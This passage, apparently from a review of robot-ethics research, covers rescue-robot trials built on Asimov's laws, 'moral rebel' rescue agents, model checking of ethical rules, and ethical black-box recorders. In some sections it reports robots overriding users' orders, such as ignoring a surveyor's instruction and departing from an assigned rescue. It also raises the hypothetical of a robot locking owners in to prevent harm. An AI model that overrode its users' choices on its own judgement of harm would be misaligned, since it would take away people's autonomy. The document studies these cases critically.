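| Stand-ins saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The rescuer saved at least one stand-in during 19 of the 33 runs, or about 58 per cent. With so few runs, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 73 per cent. The 14 runs in which it saved neither matter most, because there was clearly time to save one. The rescuer saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins overall. If it had picked one in each run and kept going, it should have saved at least 33.

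Winfield and colleagues call the fault dithering. The rescuer set off towards one stand-in, detected that the other was also in danger, turned towards that one and ran out of time. The half-second restarts had worked well with one stand-in, but they caused trouble with two because the engine kept no record of which rescue it had begun. A small change in the robots' positions could therefore reverse its choice.

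A robot that keeps changing direction can quickly run out of time to save anyone. Suppose it is midway between two people's paths, 40 cm from each, and moves at 10 cm a second. It needs 4 seconds to reach either path and has 6 seconds before both people fall. Each half-second spent going the wrong way adds a full second to the trip, because the robot has to come back. Two such detours use up the spare time, and after a third the robot can't reach either person before they fall.

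Luck played a large part in the successes. The e-pucks never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first and the rescuer had already set off before the second was detected. A more exact set-up would probably have produced more failures.

### Whom to save first

Winfield and colleagues left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought the choice should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason not to let engineers rank people. But requiring the robot to finish a rescue it has started is much less controversial, since neither person benefits if the robot saves nobody.

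A reader who commented on Winfield and colleagues' account found a remedy in Asimov's later novel *The Robots of Dawn*. The novel's robots compare the misery each choice would cause and choose the one that would cause less. If two choices are exactly equal, they pick one at random and stick to it.

The robot has to toss the coin once, store the result and stick to it. If the robot in the example above tossed again every half-second, it would reach one of the two paths in time in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. It should still be able to change course if the person it is heading for turns aside, so a designer could let it abandon a rescue only when another is clearly better. That requirement must not apply to starting a rescue. Otherwise, if two rescues were equally urgent, neither would be clearly better and the robot would carry on with its errand.

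A fixed choice, such as always saving the person on the left, would save as many people as a coin toss. In a single emergency it is also about as fair, because nobody could have known in advance which side to be on. It becomes unfair when the robot patrols the same corridor every day and the people who live on the right always have lower priority. A coin toss avoids this, and the robot can record the result so investigators can check it later.

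Ranking people is harder to defend. Many would want the robot to save a child before an adult, and participants in the research on rescues at sea wanted it to prioritise an innocent victim over two drunk ones. But a robot would have to judge age or fault from a few seconds of video, and a designer who lets them count will have trouble explaining why health or occupation should not count too.

The robot can rank rescues without ranking the value of people's lives. If it has a 90 per cent chance of saving one person and a 60 per cent chance of saving another from the same fall, going to the first prevents more expected harm, whoever they are. The same reasoning can favour the child. An adult is more likely to act on a shouted warning, so the robot can shout to the adult while it drives to the child.

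Before choosing between two people, the robot should check whether it can save both. Suppose one person will reach the hole in 5 seconds and the other in 9. The robot can get to either in 4 seconds, and from one to the other in another 4. If it goes first to the person with less time, it reaches both in time. If it goes to the other person first, it reaches the one with less time 3 seconds too late. The designer therefore has to include both orders among the robot's available actions.

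### Orders and danger to the robot

Vanderelst and Winfield used NAO robots to test whether a robot would rank a person's safety above orders, and orders above its own safety. A second NAO stood in for the person and gave orders aloud, such as "Go to location A", which the rescuer interpreted using speech recognition. The stand-in walked straight to its table, but both robots stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.

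| Situation | What the rescuer did |
|---|---|
| Its own destination was dangerous, and the stand-in stood still and gave no order | Went to the safe table instead |
| The stand-in ordered it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The stand-in walked towards the dangerous table | Got in the way, going closer to the danger than the stand-in did |
| The stand-in did the same after ordering the rescuer to the safe table | Got in the way, then obeyed |

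The paper shows the robots' tracks from five runs of each experiment, and the rescuer behaved as intended. The software was the same throughout. Only the robots' destinations, the orders and the location of the danger changed, so the results show one set of priorities producing four kinds of behaviour.

The second experiment had the least attractive result, because the rescuer robot walked into danger on an order and nobody benefited. This follows from Asimov's ranking of the laws, but an owner might prefer a robot that asked first. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal, a machine could refuse an order that endangered it unless there was an emergency.

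The conflict in the fourth experiment was mild, because the rescuer could stop the stand-in and still carry out the order a little later. An order to stand back would have been a harder test, because obeying it would have meant abandoning the rescue. The software ignored orders whenever it predicted that the stand-in would end up within about 36 cm of the danger, so it would also have ignored a surveyor who knew about the pit and told the robot to leave her alone.

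Bremner and colleagues repeated the four experiments with their new ethical layer and added a fifth. They describe one run of each and say it was representative of several. Their version of the fourth experiment was more severe because the stand-in ordered the rescuer to the same dangerous object that the stand-in was approaching. The rescuer stopped the stand-in and then walked to the dangerous object alone.

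In the third experiment, the rescuer acted without any order. The ethical layer compared five destinations: the two objects in the arena and three points on the stand-in's path. Two of these points would keep the stand-in far enough from danger, and the layer selected the one that was safer for the rescuer. But the simulation's estimate of the walking time was slightly wrong, so the rescuer came up beside the stand-in instead of waiting in front of it. The stand-in still stopped because it stopped for any robot within half a metre, but a person could have walked past.

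In the fifth experiment, the team switched on the rule that favours a long wait when the person is still far from danger. The rescuer chose a point further along the path, arrived early enough to stand directly in the way, and made a better interception, but the stand-in got much closer to the danger before it stopped. The arena was too small for the rule to work with a 1 m danger zone around the object, so the team also reduced the zone to 50 cm for this run, which means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

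In all the NAO rescues, the rescuer treated the danger as over once the stand-in had stopped, and left for its own destination. If a robot blocked a woman without explanation, she would probably start walking again as soon as it moved away. The robot should stay until she changes direction, unless it has told her about the hole.

### A First Law agent beside the lava

In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) wanted to find the practical problems that appear only when somebody programs the law. Their student project at the University of Bergen simulated a robot and a human on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of which were lava. In each round, the human moved one tile and then the robot moved one tile. Neither could move diagonally, so the robot could block the human by standing in the way.

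The human followed the shortest route to a fixed goal, even if it crossed lava. The robot did not know the goal. It inferred danger from the direction the human was facing and the distance to the nearest lava, with six tiles counting as low danger and four or fewer as high. In the run illustrated in the paper, the robot changed course after the human's fourth move, blocked the way to the lava and later went on to its own goal. The students ran the simulation many times with different starting positions and lava fields but do not report how often the robot succeeded.

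The students report two ways the robot could go wrong. When they moved the human's goal so that the route passed close to two lava tiles without crossing them, the robot still tried to stop the human. A human could also zigzag into the lava without facing it beforehand, so a robot that relied on direction alone would miss the danger. Measuring distance as well reduced this problem but made false alarms more likely. The students suggest letting the robot watch for a while before acting when it is safe to wait.

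A second scenario put two humans on a smaller grid. High danger now meant being one tile from the lava, and low danger meant being two tiles away. The robot went to the human in greater danger or, if the danger was equal, to the one who came last in the program's list. In the run shown in the paper, it failed to save one of the humans.

The list order settles ties without a random choice, but ranking people by danger has a flaw. Someone one tile from the lava and heading straight for it will step in on the next move. The robot could prevent this only by standing on the lava, which its route-finding avoids. It may therefore leave a person it could still save to go towards someone it can no longer help. A better rule would have the robot first exclude the people it cannot help, then go to whoever is in most danger among the rest.

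Alvarez and colleagues draw two main objections to the First Law from these trials. The first is that people can change their minds, so a robot can never be certain what its actions will cause. A plan with a good chance of success could satisfy a utilitarian, but the law requires that no human come to harm. They ask whether a robot that has tried and failed has broken the law, and how much effort is enough.

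This objection applies to the law as Asimov wrote it, but not to the comparative non-inaction principle. The students' program was too lenient about effort, because it defined inaction as not attempting to stop the human. A robot that made one hopeless move towards a drowning man would not have counted as inactive.

Their other objection is that the law leaves out people's freedom. A robot could obey it by locking its owners in the house or frightening them into staying there. Adding the Second Law would not help, because the robot would ignore an order to let them out if it believed they would be harmed outside. The designer could extend the meaning of "harm" to cover lost autonomy, but people disagree about what violates their autonomy, so the law would need different settings for different users. It would then lose the simplicity and universality that made it attractive. The separate rule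 on people who knowingly accept a risk deals with much of this problem while keeping harm measurable by the robot.

### Meeting other victims during a rescue

In the Bristol trials, the robot could always postpone its own task. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) studied simulated rescue vehicles whose assigned task was itself a rescue. A user sends the vehicle to fetch a particular victim, and it comes across others on the way. The title refers to agents that depart from a user's instructions for moral reasons.

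Each scenario used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, five square hazard zones and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle could carry two people and had to reach each victim within 45 time units to save them. It considered unassigned victims only if they were within five cells. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran five agent designs on the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with hazard zones that slowed the vehicle and once with zones that did not.

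| Agent | When it stops for other victims | Enters hazard zones | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Never | Yes | 100% |
| Utilitarian | When its utility score would rise | Yes | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Never | No | 81.1% |
| Combined | When its score would rise and the victim is outside the hazard zones | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | As for the combined agent, but only if it can still save the assigned victim | No | 81.1% |

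*Results when hazard zones did not slow the vehicle down.*

The last two agents performed differently because only the dutiful agent checks whether a detour would still let it reach the assigned victim. In the paper's example, the user sends the vehicle to John, but Sheila is closer. The combined agent turns aside for Sheila, and John's time runs out. The dutiful agent calculates that it cannot fetch Sheila and still reach John, so it drives on, picks up John and then has time to collect a third victim, Max.

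The dutiful agent also saved more people overall, even though its program allowed only one extra rescue per scenario. It saved an average of 1.54 people per scenario, against 1.36 for the combined agent, or about 180 more people over 1,000 scenarios. A detour adds a second rescue only if it leaves enough time to save the assigned victim. Otherwise, it may only save one person instead of another.

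These results are not a fair test of utilitarianism, because the utilitarian agent looked only a short way ahead. It scored a state by the formula

$$U = 100R + 50C - 100D - H - T$$

where $R$ is the number of people delivered to safety, $C$ the number on board, $D$ the number who have died, $H$ the exposure to hazards and $T$ the time taken. To decide on a detour, it compared its present score with its score just after picking up the extra victim. If she is five cells away over clear ground, she adds 50 points and costs about 5 in time, so the agent turns aside. If the assigned victim's time runs out later on, the loss of 100 points does not enter the comparison. A utilitarian agent that simulated the whole journey would have counted it, and would often have behaved like the dutiful one.

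The ban on hazard zones also reduced the number of victims saved. When the zones did not slow the vehicle down, the amoral agent drove straight through them and saved every assigned victim, while the deontic and dutiful agents failed to save 19 per cent. The five zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so most of the unsaved victims were probably standing inside a zone that these agents would not enter.

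Whether the ban is justified depends on who would be at risk. If the fire endangers only the vehicle, the danger does not count under the scope statement, and the robot should go in. If carrying someone through the fire would injure her, the robot needs to compare that injury with what will happen if it leaves her. The ban also helped when crossing a zone took six times as long as crossing clear ground. The amoral agent then saved 72.6 per cent of assigned victims, compared with 81.3 per cent for the deontic agent and 81.2 per cent for the dutiful one. But a robot that estimated travel times properly would avoid slow routes without a ban.

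The dutiful agent's check fits the earlier case of the robot carrying blood, which may stop for someone else only if the patient will still get the blood in time. The same check would be a bad rule for a robot delivering a parcel, since nobody's life depends on the parcel. The vehicle that drives past Sheila ought to call for help, but none of the five agents could do this.

### How the trials made rescue easier

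The hazards in all these trials were simple and the victims predictable, and in the physical trials the robot received the hazard's position in advance.

| Trial | Behaviour of the people or stand-ins | Rescuer's speed compared with theirs | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues | Drive straight, turn away from obstacles | Up to 1.4 times | 33 with two stand-ins |
| Vanderelst and Winfield | Walks straight, stops near the rescuer | About 2.7 times | 5 shown per experiment |
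| Bremner and colleagues | Walks straight, stops near the rescuer | About twice | 1 described per experiment |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Take the shortest route to a fixed goal | The same | Not stated |
| Muñoz-Avila and colleagues | Wait for the vehicle | They do not move | 1,000 per agent in each condition |

The robot's speed may matter as much as its software. A robot that moves twice as fast as the person can misjudge her path, turn round and try again. A robot slower than the person, as in the earlier pit example, usually has only one chance, and only if it starts ahead of her.

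Five successes in five runs are also weak evidence. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, a team would need 299 successes in a row. A stand-in that walks 2 m at 3 cm a second takes just over a minute, so 299 walks would take only about five and a half hours. The stand-in should sometimes sidestep the robot, speed up or set off again after stopping, because repeating one easy rescue 299 times would show only that the robot can manage that rescue.

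## Checking the decisions by formal proof and by records

Even 299 successful walks would not show that a robot always picks the least harmful action, because they would not cover every position, speed and combination of dangers. A trial also shows only what the robot did, not why. If its errand happens to take it across the woman's path, it may save her even though its rescue software is faulty.

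Model checking automatically examines every possible run of a program or model to see whether a stated property always holds. Where events could go more than one way, the checker follows one branch to its end, then goes back and follows the next. If two people can each step forward or stay put, one time step has four possible results and three time steps have 64 possible sequences. If the property fails, the checker produces a run that violates it. In practice, the model must have a finite number of states, while a real room has no such limit.

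### The hole on a grid

Dennis and colleagues therefore rebuilt the e-puck experiment on a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each time step the robot can move to any square, and each human steps towards the hole with probability one half. Before the robot moves, its consequence engine works out which squares each possible move would cross. It counts crossing the hole as a fall for the robot and crossing an occupied square as a collision. It also predicts that any human standing next to the hole will fall in.

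The checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal, but it could not confirm that no human ever falls. In several situations the hole lay between the robot and a human one step from the edge, so the robot could not reach her in a straight line without falling in.

Dennis and colleagues then proved a narrower property. If the robot believes that the first human is in danger and believes that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in. With $\Box$ for "always" and $B$ for "the robot believes", this is

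$$\Box\Big(\big(B\,\text{danger}(h_1) \wedge B\,\text{path}(h_1)\big) \rightarrow \Box\,\neg B\,\text{fallen}(h_1)\Big)$$

A belief here is a statement stored in the program, and it may be false. A robot whose camera failed could satisfy the formula even if the woman had fallen into the hole.

The same property holds for the second human, even though she usually falls into the hole. Dennis and colleagues exported their model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities, and found that the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875. The property still holds because it applies only when the robot has a safe path. Whenever both humans moved towards the hole together, the hole lay between the robot and the second human, so the property did not require a rescue.

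The robot's first move caused this. The robot could not detect any danger until the humans took a step, and by then it had already gone to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal. The engine judged that move harmless because it looked only one action ahead. A robot could satisfy the property by always keeping the hole between itself and everyone else. A designer should therefore also check how often the robot has a safe path when somebody needs help.

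These probabilities differ greatly from the results of the physical trials, in which the rescuer often saved neither stand-in. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their cruder model, in which the robot can reach any square in one time step and so cannot waste several seconds turning back and forth between two people. Because the proof applies only to this grid model, a builder needs separate evidence that the model resembles the real room.

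### Checking the choice by itself

Dennis and colleagues also checked the consequence engine alone, without the grid. It had to choose among four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and $16^4 = 65{,}536$ for all four.

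The engine selected an action that would put a human in the hole only if every other action would have done so too. It selected an action that would put the robot in the hole only if every alternative involved a fall or a human collision. These results hold regardless of how people walk or what the room looks like.

But the checker covers only the combinations its model allows, and in this model each action could involve at most one collision with a person. If the model had allowed three, the first result would be false, because the engine would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. A proof can therefore be correct for the model even if the robot would fail in a case the modeller left out.

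### Every ordering of two or three tasks

Bremner and colleagues checked the rules that ran on their NAO robot. Software translated these rules from the robot's Python code into a form the checker could use, which leaves less room for mistakes than rewriting them by hand. Translation can still introduce mistakes, so they recommend a checker that works on Python directly.

A person can end up at any distance from danger, so the checker could not try them all. However, the robot's rules only compare tasks, and on each of Asimov's laws either one task is better, the other is better, or they tie. The checker could try those three results without using the distances.

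| Law | What the check confirmed when the robot selects task 1 over task 2 | Time with two tasks | Time with three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Task 2 is no better for the human | 43 seconds | 64 hours |
| Second | If task 2 follows the human's order better, it puts her in more danger | 48 seconds | 73 hours |
| Third | If task 2 is safer for the robot, it is worse for the human or for the order | 52 seconds | 76 hours |

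As *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* retells the result, the robot broke a lower law only when every alternative broke a higher one.

The times rise steeply because the number of possible combinations of results multiplies. Comparing a pair of tasks has three possible results on each of the three laws and two on the tie-breaking rule, which makes 54 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs and so have $54^3$, or about 157,000. The checker's model grew from 1,192 states to 1,708,076, even with extra assumptions. Bremner and colleagues stopped the three-task check without those assumptions after a week.

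They consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three. In their trials, though, the robot compared five tasks, which form ten pairs, far too many to check this way. A short argument by hand can cover any number of tasks. The rule selects a task only if it beats each of the others, so if the comparisons between pairs are correct, no rejected task was better than the selected one.

Neither the argument nor the three confirmed properties guarantee that the robot selects a task. A robot that never chose one would satisfy all three properties while the woman fell. When Bremner and colleagues tried to prove that the robot eventually selects a task, the checker quickly found a counterexample. The checker's model allowed circular comparisons, as in the earlier example of three distances that nearly tie. After they assumed that the comparisons were consistent, the proof succeeded in about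 three days.

For a duty of non-inaction, this last property matters as much as the other three, and it is still too weak. "Eventually" sets no deadline, while the robot at the pit has to set off within a second. A builder would want to prove something closer to

$$\Box\big(\text{danger} \wedge \text{rescue available} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 0.5\,\text{s}}\ \text{rescue selected}\big)$$

which means that whenever there is danger and an available rescue, the robot selects one within half a second. The NAO's ethical layer ran only about once a second, so it would fail this test.

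Later work adds ways to state such duties. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites a method by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then model-checks the result, using a drone as the example. The paper itself proposes applying ethical checks throughout an AI system's development.

The assumptions behind a proof can also fail after the robot leaves the laboratory. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns one written list of assumptions into both the checker's model and a monitor that runs on the robot. If the monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, the robot can react. A delivery robot could shout a warning and call a human operator. It should not simply stop, because a person may still need help.

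### Correct choices, right rules and true beliefs

After an accident at the pit, people will want to know whether the robot applied its rule correctly, whether the rule was right and whether the robot's beliefs were true. The proofs mainly show whether it applied the rule correctly, and only for the program and the possibilities in the model.

Whether the rule is right depends on moral judgement, but a checker can help expose mistakes. *Specifying Agent Ethics* recommends writing down situations in which people agree on the answer, then checking that the system always gives it. In its example, an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The checker tried every combination of possible landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft used a public road only if no empty field was available. A similar check that the smart home always evacuated people from a fire could have revealed its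 fault before anyone relied on it.

A designer might require that the robot at the pit never hits someone if a shout would stop her, and never treats her silence as a refusal of help. These checks can show that a rule is wrong, but not that it is right in a situation the designers failed to imagine.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes another method, the "ethical Turing test". The machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of their answers match. A pass is useful evidence when the ethicist's answers are sound. But a machine can pass despite giving a terrible answer, so a robot that agrees with ethicists in 95 per cent of cases might still let a person fall into a pit.

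No proof described here shows that the robot's beliefs are true. The checker tries every combination of beliefs because it has no information about which ones the sensors will supply. If the software wrongly classifies the pit as a shadow, the robot can apply a correct rule to a false belief and drive past. Only tests of the sensors and predictions can show how often this happens.

### What a learned model changes

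If a trained neural network predicts where the woman will go, the proofs about the robot's choice can still hold, because they cover every ranking the predictions could produce, including wrong ones. But engineers no longer have a readable model of her movement, such as the straight-line assumption, whose failures they could work out in advance. They have to measure the network's errors on many people instead, and those measurements may not apply at a new site.

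If the network also makes the choice, the checker has no written rule to examine. This is true of the language models that controlled the simulated household robot, which both interpreted the scene and picked the response. *Specifying Agent Ethics* accepts that formal verification of purely learned ethical systems may be beyond current methods, which leaves testing. A long test record can justify some confidence, but it has the same problem as the 299 walks.

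A builder can keep a written rule by letting the learned system propose actions and a separate program choose among them. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that works this way. Its planner suggests plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would break. A model checker confirmed that the choosing program picks a plan that breaks a principle only if the other options are worse. This guarantee depends on correct labels and covers only the plans the planner suggests.

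*Specifying Agent Ethics* suggests that a robot that learns its users' values could store what it learns as explicit rules and recheck them against standard situations after each change. For example, if a care robot had learned to leave its owner alone, the check could reveal that under the new rule it would also leave her alone when she was unconscious.

### The ethical black box

Proofs are completed before an accident, but investigators also need evidence from the moments leading up to it. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an ethical black box, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that the box must store the internal states of the robot's ethical software as well as its sensor readings, because an investigator could use those states to see why the robot chose wrongly.

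*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for the device. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. Every record has a date, a time and a checksum (a number that reveals damaged data). When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The draft is better suited to recording a robot's wrong actions than its failures to act. It has an optional field for the robot's decision and the reason for it; in the example entry, the robot turned left because it detected an obstacle. It has no dedicated field for predictions or rejected actions, though a manufacturer can define extra fields. A robot that logs a decision only when it changes course will log no decision when it drives past someone in danger.

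The suggested recording rate is also too slow for the pit example. The draft's default is one set of movement and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and one camera image about every 10 seconds. In the 5 seconds before the woman falls, the recorder would store two or three sets of readings and, about half the time, no image.

Bremner and colleagues built a recorder closer to what this duty needs. Each time their ethical layer compared tasks, it logged the robots' positions, each task it considered and its scores, the stored beliefs, the rule it used and the result. An investigator can see from this log that the robot considered a rescue and what it chose instead.

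A recorder may also overwrite the evidence of a failure to act. Some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds of data, which can be enough if the crash triggers the recorder to save them. A robot that never detected the woman has no such trigger, so it drives on and may record over the only evidence before anyone finds her. Its recorder should therefore hold many hours of data, as flight recorders do, even though this means storing more images of passers-by and protecting their privacy.

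### Reading the record after a failure to act

Suppose the woman fell into the pit and the robot continued its errand without shouting. Several faults could have caused this, and each would leave a different trace.

| Entry | What it might show | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and tracked positions | She is in the image, but the software did not track her | Detection |
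| Her predicted path and chance of injury | The path misses the pit | Prediction |
| Every action considered | A shout is not on the list | The part that generates actions |
| Predicted harm for each action | A shout scored best, but the robot selected its errand | The program that applies the rule |
| The rule and thresholds used | Her chance of death was 0.9 per cent, just below the 1 per cent threshold | The rule, or the estimate |
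| Anything she said | She told the robot that she had seen the pit | Possibly nowhere |
| Commands, movements and sounds | The robot sent a command to shout, but its microphone recorded no shout | The loudspeaker |

The record must include the original images, because the software's list of detected people won't include anyone the software missed. It should also include the times, since a correct decision may have come a second too late, and the software version, so that investigators can tell whether the robot was running the program that the checker examined.

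*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes a similar record of why a robot chose one action over its alternatives. It suggests scoring these records on whether investigators can trace the evidence, reconstruct the decision and follow events without gaps in time. Gaps are a particular problem when a robot may have failed to act, because a missing record can look the same as inaction.

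*Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes an open-source tool, the Robotic Black Box, that runs separately from the robot's other software and stores its messages in a searchable database. Engineers choose in advance which messages it stores, so to check the robot's decisions later, they have to include its predictions and the actions it rejected.

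*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which a care robot fails to raise the alarm after an elderly woman called Rose falls from a chair in her kitchen. The robot's black box has no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, had errors in its sensor data, and asked aloud for help with the connection. A cleaner testifies that she wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which may explain the sensor errors.

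The investigators link these facts with why-because analysis, a method that counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. They include "unevents", things that should have happened but did not. They therefore separate Rose's fall, which the robot did not cause, from the robot's failure to raise the alarm. They also find that working sensors alone would not have raised the alarm, because it still depended on the broken connection. Their first recommendation is a backup link through the mobile network.

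Rose's robot may have applied its rule perfectly, since it had no belief that she had fallen. A proof about its choices would not have helped her. The investigators also could not rely on the recorder alone, since they learned about the disinfectant from a person. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), from the same research project, describes a test of this kind of investigation. Volunteers interviewed the exoskeleton's wearer and the witnesses to a staged accident, and compared their accounts with the black box data.

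Investigators also need access to the data. Bremner and colleagues complain that makers of partly autonomous vehicles have let only their own experts examine the recordings, and argue that outside scrutiny should outweigh the makers' fear of liability. When a robot fails to rescue someone, its maker may have the most to lose from what the record shows.

### Who answers for the machinery

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, found in robot experiments that the mechanism for protecting people can also serve competitive or harmful aims. Formal proof does not remove this danger, because a model checker can confirm that a program follows a rule whether the rule is good or bad.

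Vanderelst and Winfield support building ethical robots but conclude that engineering cannot prevent their misuse. They regard robots as tools and hold that humans are always responsible for how robots behave, so they call for regulation backed by law. For the robot at the pit, somebody therefore has to approve its rule, control changes to its software and take responsibility for both when a woman falls.
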